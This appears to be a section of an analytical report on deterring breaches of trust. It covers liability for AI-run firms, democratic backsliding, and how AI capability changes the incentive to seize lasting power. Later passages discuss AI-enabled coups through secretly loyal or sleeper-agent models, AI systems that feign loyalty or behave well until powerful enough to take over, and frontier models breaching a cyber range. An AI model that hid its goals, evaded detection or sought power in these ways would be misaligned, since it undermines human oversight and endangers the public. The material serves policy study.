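Prosecutors could still charge the people who own the organization or put the system in charge. But many crimes require intent, and those people may not have known what the system was doing. A legislature could instead make it an offence to run such a system without proper supervision, whether or not anything goes wrong. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this suits offenders with limited assets because most dangerous acts do no harm, so the penalty for a dangerous act can be much smaller than one for the harm itself. In the factory example, if inspectors catch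 missing precautions one time in five, any fine above 15 is enough to make the owner pay for the precautions, and even the owner with assets of 40 could pay a fine of that size.

Fines on an AI-run organization work mainly through its owners. A system that cares about the organization's money might respond to Becker's rule directly, but we can't assume that any given system will. The owners can respond by choosing a safer system or watching it more closely. To them, a breach that the system plans on its own is closer to an accident than to a crime, so Shavell's factory is the better model. An owner with little at stake will spend less on supervision, just as the poorer factory owner spent less on precautions.

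An AI agent can have very little to lose. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, had a little over $60,000 of its budget left after five months. If the shop were a separate company with no other assets, it could pay about 6 percent of a $1 million claim. The "A-corp" that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose would give AI agents property that they could lose, but it would be as hard to collect damages from an A-corp with little property as from a company with two taxis. An owner could also set up hundreds of A-corps. The law would have to require minimum assets or make owners liable.

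Closing an AI-run organization stops its system from doing further harm there, whatever the system cares about. The prospect of closure might also deter a system whose plans depend on staying in operation, but only if good conduct keeps it running, and in Saklakov's model it doesn't.

### Fines, near-misses and insurance for AI developers

The European Union's AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose AI models to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If a larger company has an even chance of being fined, its expected fine is at most 1.5 percent of a year's turnover. That may be enough to deter it from skipping a safety test. But a breach that permanently raised yearly profits by just 0.1 percent of turnover would be worth 2 percent of a year's turnover at a discount factor of δ = 0.95, so the fine wouldn't deter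 it.

In this case the law caps the fine well below what the company could pay. But the European Commission can also restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. A company that earns a tenth of its turnover from one model in Europe would soon lose more from a withdrawal than from the maximum fine.

Catastrophes pose a different problem, because no fine or lawsuit could recover the cost from any company afterward. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

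Suppose a developer with assets of 5,000 releases a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000 in harm. The expected harm is 100, but the developer can lose only its 5,000, so its expected loss is 5. If the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of a near-miss of the same kind, a court can make up the difference by adding about 1,000 to the damages for a near-miss, which the developer can pay. If the chance of a near-miss is only 1 in 100, the court would have to add about 10,000, which is more than it could collect.

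The proposal therefore works best for disasters that give plenty of warning. An AI system planning to take power might well avoid near-misses, since each one would alert people to the danger. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

Che and Spier raise two general objections to punitive damages. First, punitive damages give companies more reason to hide their assets. This objection also applies to Weil's proposal. Second, punitive damages fall on companies that can pay, which tend to be those whose accidents did little harm and which society would rather encourage. The second objection is weaker against Weil's proposal because it covers only accidents that reveal a much larger risk.

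Compulsory insurance could ensure that such damages are paid, but insurers are cautious about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, though, including through Lloyd's of London. A law that required cover for every AI-run organization would force many of them to close if few insurers would sell it, much as the Texas rule drove out some small drillers.

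Insurers also limit how much they will pay. If a policy pays at most 1,000, the insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about the rest of a 100,000 loss. The insurer will inspect for the common failures that lead to ordinary claims, and perhaps reduce them considerably. To make it look for rare failures too, the law would have to charge for near-misses or require the safeguards directly.

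## When a government can subvert the election that would remove it

A court can fine a company because the police will enforce its judgment. A government that loses an election commands the police, and often the army, so no outside authority can hold it to its promise to leave, as Fearon points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006). Yet governments regularly leave office after losing elections. Political scientists have spent decades studying why, so democracy is probably the best-studied case of actors who could commit one breach and keep power.

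### Why a loser might leave

Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that a losing party accepts defeat if its chance of returning to office is worth more to it than trying to stay in power now. Democracy is then *self-enforcing*, meaning that the parties comply out of self-interest, whether or not they care about democratic rules.

Suppose a party gets 10 per period in office and 2 in opposition. If it seizes power successfully, it gets 10 per period permanently, and if it tries and fails, it gets 0. A very patient party cares only about its long-run average. With even odds in each election, it averages 6 per period by complying, so it does better by attempting a seizure only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If it expects to win only one election in ten, it averages 2.8 by complying, and the threshold falls to 28 percent. Losing voters can therefore give a party a reason to seize power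 even if its military support has not grown.

A government also has less reason to subvert an election when life in opposition is comfortable. If opposition were worth 5 instead of 2, the threshold at even odds would rise to 75 percent. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, mentions a generous pension as one reason for a defeated leader to step down.

Patience helps a little here even though the prize is permanent, because a party that has just lost must first spend a term in opposition. At even odds, the threshold is 58 percent with a discount factor of δ = 0.95 per term and 40 percent with δ = 0.5.

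The winner's rivals have to comply too, and this limits which election results a democracy can survive. In Fearon's restatement of Przeworski's argument, a rich party and a poor party can each try to seize power permanently by force, but fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose it destroys 30 percent and the rich would win four fights in five. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of permanent office to the rich and 0.14 to the poor, so the rich comply only if they win at least 56 percent of elections, and the poor only if they win at least 14 percent. If fighting were more destructive, both parties would comply under a wider range of election results. If it destroyed 60 percent, for example, the rich would comply as long as they won at least 32 percent of elections.

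Fearon objects that this argument doesn't require an election. The parties could share power by tossing a coin, and they could weight the coin to match their military strength, which they can't do with voters. If they dislike risk, they would do even better to let one ruler divide the proceeds every year. If the threat of revolt can make the loser of an election leave office, it could presumably make an unelected ruler behave. Fearon's own explanation for elections is that they help people resist together.

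### Citizens who must act together

So far we have taken the probability of success as given, but it depends on how many people resist, and each person's willingness to resist depends on what they expect others to do.

Barry Weingast's 1997 model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. A group that challenges the ruler loses something by doing so, and the challenge works only if both groups join it. The ruler can therefore rob one group and leave the other alone, hoping that the second group won't join a challenge. The groups can protect themselves by agreeing to challenge any violation against either one. Each has reason to keep this agreement, because a group that stands aside once can expect no help when it is the victim. The groups have to agree on what counts as a violation, even if they dislike each other or want different policies.

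Suppose a seizure of power succeeds 90 percent of the time when citizens are divided and 20 percent of the time when they resist together. A party that expects to win half its elections will then comply if it thinks joint resistance is at least 43 percent likely, while one that expects to win a tenth of them will comply only if it thinks joint resistance is at least 89 percent likely.

Fearon extends Weingast's model to a large population. For example, a ruler might receive 100 each period, share some of it among 100 citizens and keep the rest. The citizens then decide whether to protest, and each protester bears some loss for doing so. If enough citizens protest, the ruler loses office and gets nothing from then on.

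If everyone can see who received what, the citizens can keep up to 95 per period. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 once and is then removed. At δ = 0.95, keeping only 5 per period is also worth 100 in total, so the ruler gains nothing by taking everything. The ordinary restraint condition applies again here because removing the ruler prevents the gain from lasting. Each citizen is willing to protest because, if anyone fails to, nobody will expect resistance in future and the ruler will take everything. Someone who receives 0.95 per period would give up as much as about 18 to prevent that, whereas someone who receives almost nothing has little reason to protest.

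But the same population can be stuck with a ruler who takes everything, because nobody protests if they expect to be alone. Fearon admits that in a large country nobody would notice if one person stayed home. It helps if the "citizens" are organized groups, or if a large enough protest is safe, and perhaps even fun, to join.

Citizens do much worse if each sees only their own share, because the ruler can then cut off one person, whose solitary protest nobody else notices. If protests are visible only above some minimum size, the ruler can do this to any citizen, and Fearon proves that the citizens get nothing in any equilibrium without protests.

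An election solves this problem. Each citizen votes for the ruler after receiving the agreed share and against the ruler otherwise, so the result shows how many citizens received their share, which none of them could see alone. The citizens rebel if the ruler cancels the election, or loses it and stays. Everyone can see either event, so everyone knows when to rebel, and the citizens can again get 95. As long as they are ready to rebel in those cases, they only have to vote on an ordinary election day.

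Elections also save citizens from having to rebel whenever times are bad. Fearon shows this with a single citizen, who can't tell whether a bad year is the ruler's fault. Suppose bad luck wipes out the citizen's share one year in ten, and rebelling lowers the citizen's payoff by 20. A citizen who could see what the ruler did would get 85.5 per period on average. A citizen who can't see this must rebel after every bad year to keep the ruler honest, and gets about 75. If the citizen can vote the ruler out instead, the average is about 77. Most of the loss remains because even honest rulers lose office through bad luck, and they need a larger share to make honesty worthwhile.

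In these models, a defeated ruler gets nothing whether she leaves or waits for the rebellion, so she may as well leave. A real ruler may have a better option. In the published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), Fearon considers a ruling faction that controls the army and would rather fight than leave. The winners might offer to pay it to go, but it may not believe they would keep paying, which is the commitment problem Powell describes. Fearon finds that the faction may still leave if it can hope to win a later election, although voters then have less control over their leaders. Przeworski's condition therefore still applies, alongside the threat of revolt.

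### Why 49 percent is different from 51

A leader who wins 49 percent of the vote leaves office while one who wins 51 percent stays, even though the two are almost equally popular. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, explain this without assuming that anyone respects the rules for their own sake. In their model, an election only shows roughly how popular the leader is. But if people expect a huge protest against any leader who stays on with less than half the vote, each of them expects many others to join, which makes protesting safer. The leader foresees the protest and leaves before it starts.

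This works only if the result is informative and citizens aren't too polarized. In a very polarized society, people decide whether to protest based on how they feel about the leader, and the 50 percent line no longer affects what they expect of one another. The leader may still step down, but only when the result suggests that protests will be large, which can happen even if the official count shows a victory.

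Fraud can also be hard to recognize. Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential Achilles' heel of elections, because if citizens disagree about whether a leader cheated, they once again lack a shared signal to rebel. A careful leader might ban one opponent, buy off part of the electoral commission and add votes in a few districts, without doing anything that everyone recognizes as the moment to rebel.

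Independent monitors can help by giving everyone the same information. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers visited polling stations more or less at random. In the first round, the incumbent received almost 6 percent less of the vote on average at the stations they visited. This is good evidence that he gained from fraud and that observers reduced it at those stations, but it doesn't show whether their reports helped anyone coordinate a protest.

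Apolte doubts that agreement on the facts is enough. Where protesters risk injury or arrest, each person would rather let others take the risk, even if all agree that the leader has cheated. He therefore looks at the judges, police chiefs and generals whose obedience a leader needs. An official who joins a breach may share the spoils, but may lose his job or face prosecution if the public stops the leader in time. The officials cannot see one another's choices, so each will obey only if he expects enough others to.

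The leader also has trouble buying officials' help, because once he is secure he can keep the spoils for himself. Apolte finds that officials are more likely to cooperate when the leader is popular, corruption is common and the branches of government are weakly separated. This assumes that a leader needs people to carry out his orders, which may not stay true as AI systems improve.

### Legal ways to tilt an election

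A government can also improve its odds of staying in power without clearly breaking any rule. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, studies acts that the rules allow but that many people suspect are forbidden. Writers on the subject often cite Republican senators' refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on President Obama's Supreme Court nominee, and proposals to add friendly justices to that court.

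According to Ingham, when an act may or may not be a violation, some citizens protest against it and others defend it. Both sides may be sincere, but each begins to suspect that the other cares only about its party. The harm comes later, when a leader commits a plain violation and people are less sure that their fellow citizens will join them in resisting it. An aspiring autocrat therefore has reason to seek out doubtful cases. Ingham doesn't conclude that democrats should always avoid such acts, because a doubtful act may protect democracy in some other way, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

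Parties may hold back because they fear retaliation. Gretchen Helmke, Mary Kroeger and Jack Paine modelled this in *Democracy by Deterrence* (2022). A party in office could redraw districts or make it harder for its rival's supporters to vote, but it knows the rival could do the same later. This deters both parties if they have similar opportunities. Deterrence fails when the law allows one party to do much more damage than the other, for example because its rival's voters are concentrated in cities and mapmakers can easily pack them into a few districts.

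The payoffs from Przeworski's example show why. If both parties can raise an incumbent's chance of re-election to 70 percent, each still governs half the time and averages 6, so neither gains in the long run. But if one party can reach 70 percent and the other only 55, the first governs 60 percent of the time and averages 6.8, while its rival averages 5.2. The rival's threshold for seizing power then falls from 60 to 52 percent, so the first party's legal advantage gives its rival more reason to seize power illegally.

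Voters could stop this by punishing politicians who tilt the rules in their own favour. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how many would. They had about 1,700 Americans choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party, policies and background varied at random. Some candidates also supported an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or ignoring rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

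Taking an undemocratic position lost a candidate about 12 percent of the vote on average. But voters can easily reject a candidate when the alternative belongs to the same party, and in most real elections the candidates belong to different parties. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would desert their preferred candidate over an undemocratic position. Losing those voters could decide a close race, but a candidate with a comfortable lead could ignore the loss.

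Graham and Svolik also studied a real election for comparison. The day before a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter, after many people had already voted by post. He won, but Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with votes cast on the day and found that he had lost support mainly in politically mixed areas.

The experiment covers the sort of small step that Fearon worries about, though people may be more forgiving of an invented candidate who wants fewer polling stations than of a president who cancels an election. If people excuse each small step by their own side, the leader may face much weaker opposition by the time he takes a large one. Polarization would make this worse. Chong and Gradstein find in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* that polarization tends to rise before democracies collapse, though this doesn't prove that it causes the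 collapse.

### How common backsliding is

The most widely used figures come from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those no longer are.

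Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned such figures in 2024, suggesting that ratings might be falling partly because experts had become gloomier. They looked instead at measures that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little evidence of growing pessimism in the ratings. They also argued that Little and Meng's indicators miss how modern autocrats keep holding elections while weakening the courts, the press and the opposition.

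The United States shows how hard it is to tell whether expert judgments or election results better measure democratic decline. Nord and colleagues report that Congress's ability to constrain the president fell in 2025 to its lowest level in over 100 years, while the quality of elections stayed about the same. A count of election results would miss a serious decline if the experts are right, but would be the better guide if they are merely alarmed. A few more elections should help settle the question, but waiting for them is risky if the experts are right.

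The answer also depends on what one counts. Kaufman (2025) cites Daniel Treisman's observation that liberal democracies fell from 24 to 19 percent of all countries after 2010, while the share of democracies of any kind stayed close to its all-time high. Kaufman agrees that outright collapse is far from an epidemic, but adds that counts of collapses leave out the larger number of countries that become less democratic without collapsing. The decline also looks much worse when countries are weighted by population. By V-Dem's ratings, the average country is about as democratic as in 1995, but the level of democracy for the average person is back to that of 1978, partly because India has become less democratic.

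Both sides of this dispute could be partly right. If open breaches provoke resistance and ambiguous ones don't, as Fearon's model implies, ambitious leaders will choose the ambiguous ones. Incumbents will then still lose some elections, and experts will disagree about how much else has changed.

### How long the power lasts

Coups are the fastest and most visible way to seize power. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Plotters presumably wait for a good moment, so the odds at a random moment would be worse. A 50% chance of success would easily tempt officers who have no chance of winning an election, though not the party in Przeworski's example that wins half its elections.

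A quick attempt to seize power can fail, as it did when South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024. But the armies of Burkina Faso and Niger, which took power in 2022 and 2023, have since postponed elections and tightened their control.

Elected leaders usually take longer. Serbia was a liberal democracy when its decline began in 2009, and by V-Dem's classification it stopped being a democracy in 2014. Hungary's decline also began in 2009, and by the same classification it stopped being one in 2018. By those dates, each government had held office for years and could shape the next election in many small ways.

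In *U-turns*, a 2025 V-Dem Institute policy brief, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg count 99 such declines in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of them. V-Dem counts a decline only after a country's score has dropped by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This leaves out leaders who gave up or lost early, so 80 percent is not the success rate for all attempts. More than half of all democracies had no such decline after 1994.

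Since 1994, democracy has returned in 54 percent of the countries where it broke down, through what Nord and Lindberg call a U-turn. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) describes a U-turn as a period of decline that leads directly into a recovery. On average, the decline stopped within about five years. After ten years, recovery became close to impossible, and Bolivia is the only possible exception that Nord and Lindberg mention.

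Nord (2025) gives a similar overall figure, with 102 U-turns in 198 declines since 1900, but this includes many countries that were already autocracies. The number of declines can also fall because new autocracies have become stable. Nord and colleagues point out that Russia and Türkiye have left V-Dem's list of declining countries for this reason.

The recoveries may not last. *U-turns* says that most countries return to roughly their earlier level of democracy. *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) contrasts this optimistic research with another team's study of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Nearly 90 percent of them failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. The two findings are compatible, since a country can recover and then relapse. But the prospect of a second chance may encourage a party that hopes to entrench itself.

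Other findings suggest autocrats are less secure than they look. Chong and Gradstein find that autocracies seem to outlast democracies, but most of this advantage disappears once they account for the mix of countries and periods in the data. According to Re: Russia, Lindberg thinks today's autocrats are consolidating power less thoroughly than those of the twentieth century did.

Democracy isn't secure either. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years, or about a 4 percent chance of failure each year. The next constitution may also be democratic, but suppose a party expects its rival to take over permanently when the current one fails, leaving the party with nothing. At δ = 0.95 per year, the value of complying then falls from 6 to about 3.3 per year. If the party could seize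 power permanently itself, its threshold would fall from 60 to 33 percent. Fear that a rival will seize power can therefore lead a party to consider doing the same.

### What this means for persistence

In the earlier calculations, an entrenched position was equally likely to end in every period. The evidence on U-turns suggests that power seized from within a democracy is fragile for about one electoral term and much harder to dislodge after ten years. This may be partly because weak autocrats fall early, leaving only strong ones, but a party deciding whether to attempt a seizure faces the same odds either way.

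Patience is less of a safeguard with these odds than it would be with a constant risk of losing power. Suppose half of all successful seizures collapse quickly and the rest last for good. A very patient party cares much more about what happens after a collapse than about the few years before it. If it can go back to competing for votes at even odds, a successful seizure is worth 8, the average of 10 for lasting power and 6 for competing. Complying is also worth 6, so an attempt is better than complying if its chance of success is above 75 percent. If the party gets nothing after a collapse, a successful seizure is worth only 5, and the party won't try even if it is certain to succeed at first.

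Punishing failed autocrats is less effective against a party that expects to win one election in ten. Complying is worth only 2.8 to that party, so it would still try to seize power if its chance of success were above 56 percent. Punishment also gives an entrenched ruler more reason to cling to power, which could make recoveries rarer.

The punishment has to spare leaders who merely lost an election. If defeated parties expected prosecution whatever they had done, opposition would be worth 0 instead of 2. A permanent seizure would then be worth attempting if its chance of success were above 50 percent for the party with even odds of winning the election, or above 10 percent for the weaker party.

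## How growing capability changes the largest gain within reach

So far, the party deciding whether to seize power has faced a fixed prize and fixed odds of success. More capable AI could change both, whether an AI system makes the decision itself or people use it as a tool. A larger prize would not necessarily weaken restraint, because greater capability also raises what an actor gains by staying honest, and the actor's opponents may be becoming more capable too.

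### What capability does to each term

As before, permanent entrenchment is worth attempting when the success probability s exceeds

(c − f)/(e − f),

or 0.23 with the usual payoffs from keeping faith (c = 10), entrenchment (e = 30) and failure (f = 4). Changing them moves the threshold as follows:

| Change | c | e | f | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 4 | 0.23 |
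| Entrenchment doubles in value | 10 | 60 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation doubles in value | 20 | 30 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Failure doubles in value | 10 | 30 | 8 | 0.09 |
| Cooperation and entrenchment double | 20 | 60 | 4 | 0.29 |
| All three double | 20 | 60 | 8 | 0.23 |

If the values of cooperation and entrenchment both double, the actor needs better odds of success, because a failed attempt now loses it 16 per period instead of 6. If the payoff from failure also doubles, the threshold returns to 0.23, so a technology that doubled every payoff would leave restraint unchanged. Restraint weakens if the value of entrenchment grows sufficiently faster than the value of cooperation. Once the value of cooperation (c) has doubled to 20, with the payoff from failure (f) still at 4, the value of entrenchment (e) must exceed about 73 before the threshold falls below 0.23.

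As an AI system becomes more capable, the value of honest trade and the largest gain from a breach of trust can both grow. Which grows faster depends on what the system is good at. A system that runs a steel mill more cheaply makes honest trade more valuable, but it also raises the gain from seizing a second mill. A system that is good at breaking into other companies' networks increases what its owner could seize, but adds little to honest trade unless the owner sells security testing.

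Raising the payoff after failure from 4 to 8 lowers the chance of success needed to make a breach worthwhile slightly more than doubling the prize does, though this payoff gets less attention. Greater capability could raise it in several ways. A system with copies on other computers may keep running after its owner shuts one copy down, and an attacker whom nobody can identify loses no customers. If failure left the actor with the full 10 it would have had without a breach, any chance of success would be enough.

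Persistence can matter more than the size of the prize. At δ = 0.95, an attempt is never worthwhile when entrenchment has an 80 percent chance of surviving each period. Doubling the prize to 60 lowers the threshold for a worthwhile attempt to 0.51, while raising the chance of survival to 98 percent instead lowers it to 0.32.

The actor's chance of success depends on both sides' capability. Suppose it equals the actor's share of the total strength. An actor with a strength of 1 against its opponents' 9 then has a 10 percent chance. If both sides become ten times stronger, the chance is still 10 percent. If only the actor does, the chance rises to 10/19, or 53 percent. If the opponents have tripled their strength by then, it is 10/37, or 27 percent, still above the original threshold of 23 percent. In this example, an actor is most dangerous when it adopts a new capability well before its opponents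 do.

### AI-enabled coups

The leader in Apolte's model needs officials who will obey. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary.

Refusal can matter a lot even when each official will probably obey. Suppose a coup needs ten officials, and each would go along with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten go along is about 11 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace four of them, the chance rises to 26 percent, enough to tempt the actor with a threshold of 23 percent. The party that wins half its elections had a threshold of 60 percent, so it would have to replace eight. Real officials don't decide independently, but this may well strengthen the effect of replacing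 some of them. An official who is waiting to see what the others do has more reason to obey if he knows that most of them are AI systems that always obey.

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is that a leader could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. During a military crisis, for example, a head of state might insist that new combat robots obey both the law and his orders. If nobody decides which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order.

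Second, the loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until the army was using some of them. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a developer can plant hidden behaviour, but not that loyalty to one person would survive several generations of training and testing.

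A few people could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. They might use these systems to take control of military robots or to find loopholes in the constitution. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

The same systems could help the new rulers stay in power. A strike does less damage when machines do the work. The rulers could also replace the allies who helped them, leaving them fewer people to share the spoils with or to fear. In the restraint condition, e and q would rise along with s.

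Forethought thinks that such rulers could stay in power indefinitely, but its argument also gives a reason to doubt this. If the AI systems only pretend to be loyal, the coup may succeed for a while, until the systems seize power for themselves. Everyone else would still be badly off, but a leader weighing a coup would have to count this as a risk.

All three of Forethought's risk factors require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it. Forethought expects strong pressure to make such systems follow the law, and it gives no probability of a coup. But it makes a good case that laws and constitutions depend on many people being able to refuse to cooperate, and that automation could reduce their number without anyone intending a coup.

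### When a lead feeds on itself

A country or company might also gain lasting power by pulling far ahead of its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough for world domination. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, studies an economic version, in which a lead in AI keeps widening until followers can hardly compete.

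Sytsma's model has two economies and AI that can do any human job. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both measured in logarithms. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware isn't scarce, the two gaps change over time at the rates

change in x = mz − ax,

change in z = nx − bz.

Here m is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and n is how strongly better technology widens its use. The rates a and b are how quickly each gap would close by itself as followers copy the leader. When a and b are both positive, the lead widens if mn > ab. If each gap would close by 20 percent a year, ab is 0.04. The lead then fades if m and n are both 0.1, because mn is 0.01, but grows if they are both 0.3, because mn is 0.09.

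The rate a can also be negative. The leader then uses its better AI to improve AI faster than its rival can, so the quality gap keeps widening and the lead grows even if m and n are zero. Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could respond. A leader that rich could spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower earns in ten, using only a tenth of its income.

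Those percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they aren't forecasts. The range for a runs from 0.3 to −0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should have had a quality gap that feeds on itself. The hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of these runs, but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The result therefore depends mostly on whether a technological lead feeds on itself. Sytsma derived the extreme value of −0.5 from rough assumptions about how much AI could speed up research and how much of the speed-up rivals would fail to match.

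The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR warned that the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and it attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

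Even if the estimate is right, a leader that speeds up doesn't necessarily widen its lead. Rivals also use AI in their research, and if it helps them as much, the gap stays the same. The study covered only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether AI is helping rivals as much.

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent and doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone. The model also leaves out alliances and political responses, and its leader breaks no promise. The leader's wealth still matters for reputation, because a very rich country may lose little if a much poorer one stops trading with it. The punishment payoff p then moves closer to c, as it does for a supplier with many other customers.

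Waiting also makes it harder for the follower to respond. Sytsma tested restrictions that began only once the leader was five times as rich. The harshest package prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps when the quality gap didn't reinforce itself, but only 12 percent when it did.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Repeated dealings normally make cooperation possible, but if a breakthrough could settle the contest, neither side can count on a next round in which to punish the other. Root finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or the spread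 of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

### The case that capability isn't power

In the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, and should concentrate on doing so.

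"AI as Normal Technology" expects institutions to slow the adoption of AI. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then organizations have to learn to use it. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity, because factories needed a new layout before they could benefit. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their makers couldn't safely test them at full scale.

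Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. This practice works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that behaves until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI.

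Defenders gain from AI as well. A company can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker finds them, and the company knows those systems better than the attacker does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that capability spreads quickly. They say adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only months behind.

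If they are right, exclusive access won't last long. In the contest above, an actor with a 53 percent chance of success would soon be back at 10 percent. But an actor that expects to lose its lead may also hurry to use it. Suppose the actor earns 10 this year and expects only 7 a year after that, because its rivals will have caught up. At δ = 0.95, keeping faith is worth 143 instead of 200. If the actor can still entrench itself permanently this year, its threshold falls from 0.23 to 0.12. It is in much the same position as de Figueiredo's weak party during a rare term in office.

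Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, so slow adoption won't protect a hospital from hackers. They therefore want governments to invest in better defences. They also recall that attackers had the upper hand for a while on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites. Defenders eventually caught up, but that would be too late if one breach had already given an attacker lasting power.

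More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. The most direct route to a coup that Forethought describes is through the army, so the essay doesn't address it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss lasting power in general, however. They list concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks of normal technology, since people will use AI to advance their own interests. They also admit that a company could become so powerful that its eventual failure through carelessness would be little consolation.

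Much of the disagreement is about how quickly institutions will adopt AI. Forethought expects competition to push armies, governments and AI companies to automate quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no such rush in important civilian work. Slow adoption probably protects better against entrenchment than against the first break-in. An attacker can enter a network in hours, but governing a country takes a working administration, and nobody can yet staff one with AI.

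### What the capability tests measure

AI systems have become better at breaking into computer systems. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder test that December, in which two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

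AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the systems that held the company's research. AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

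The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking through the outer computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

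The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models might have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

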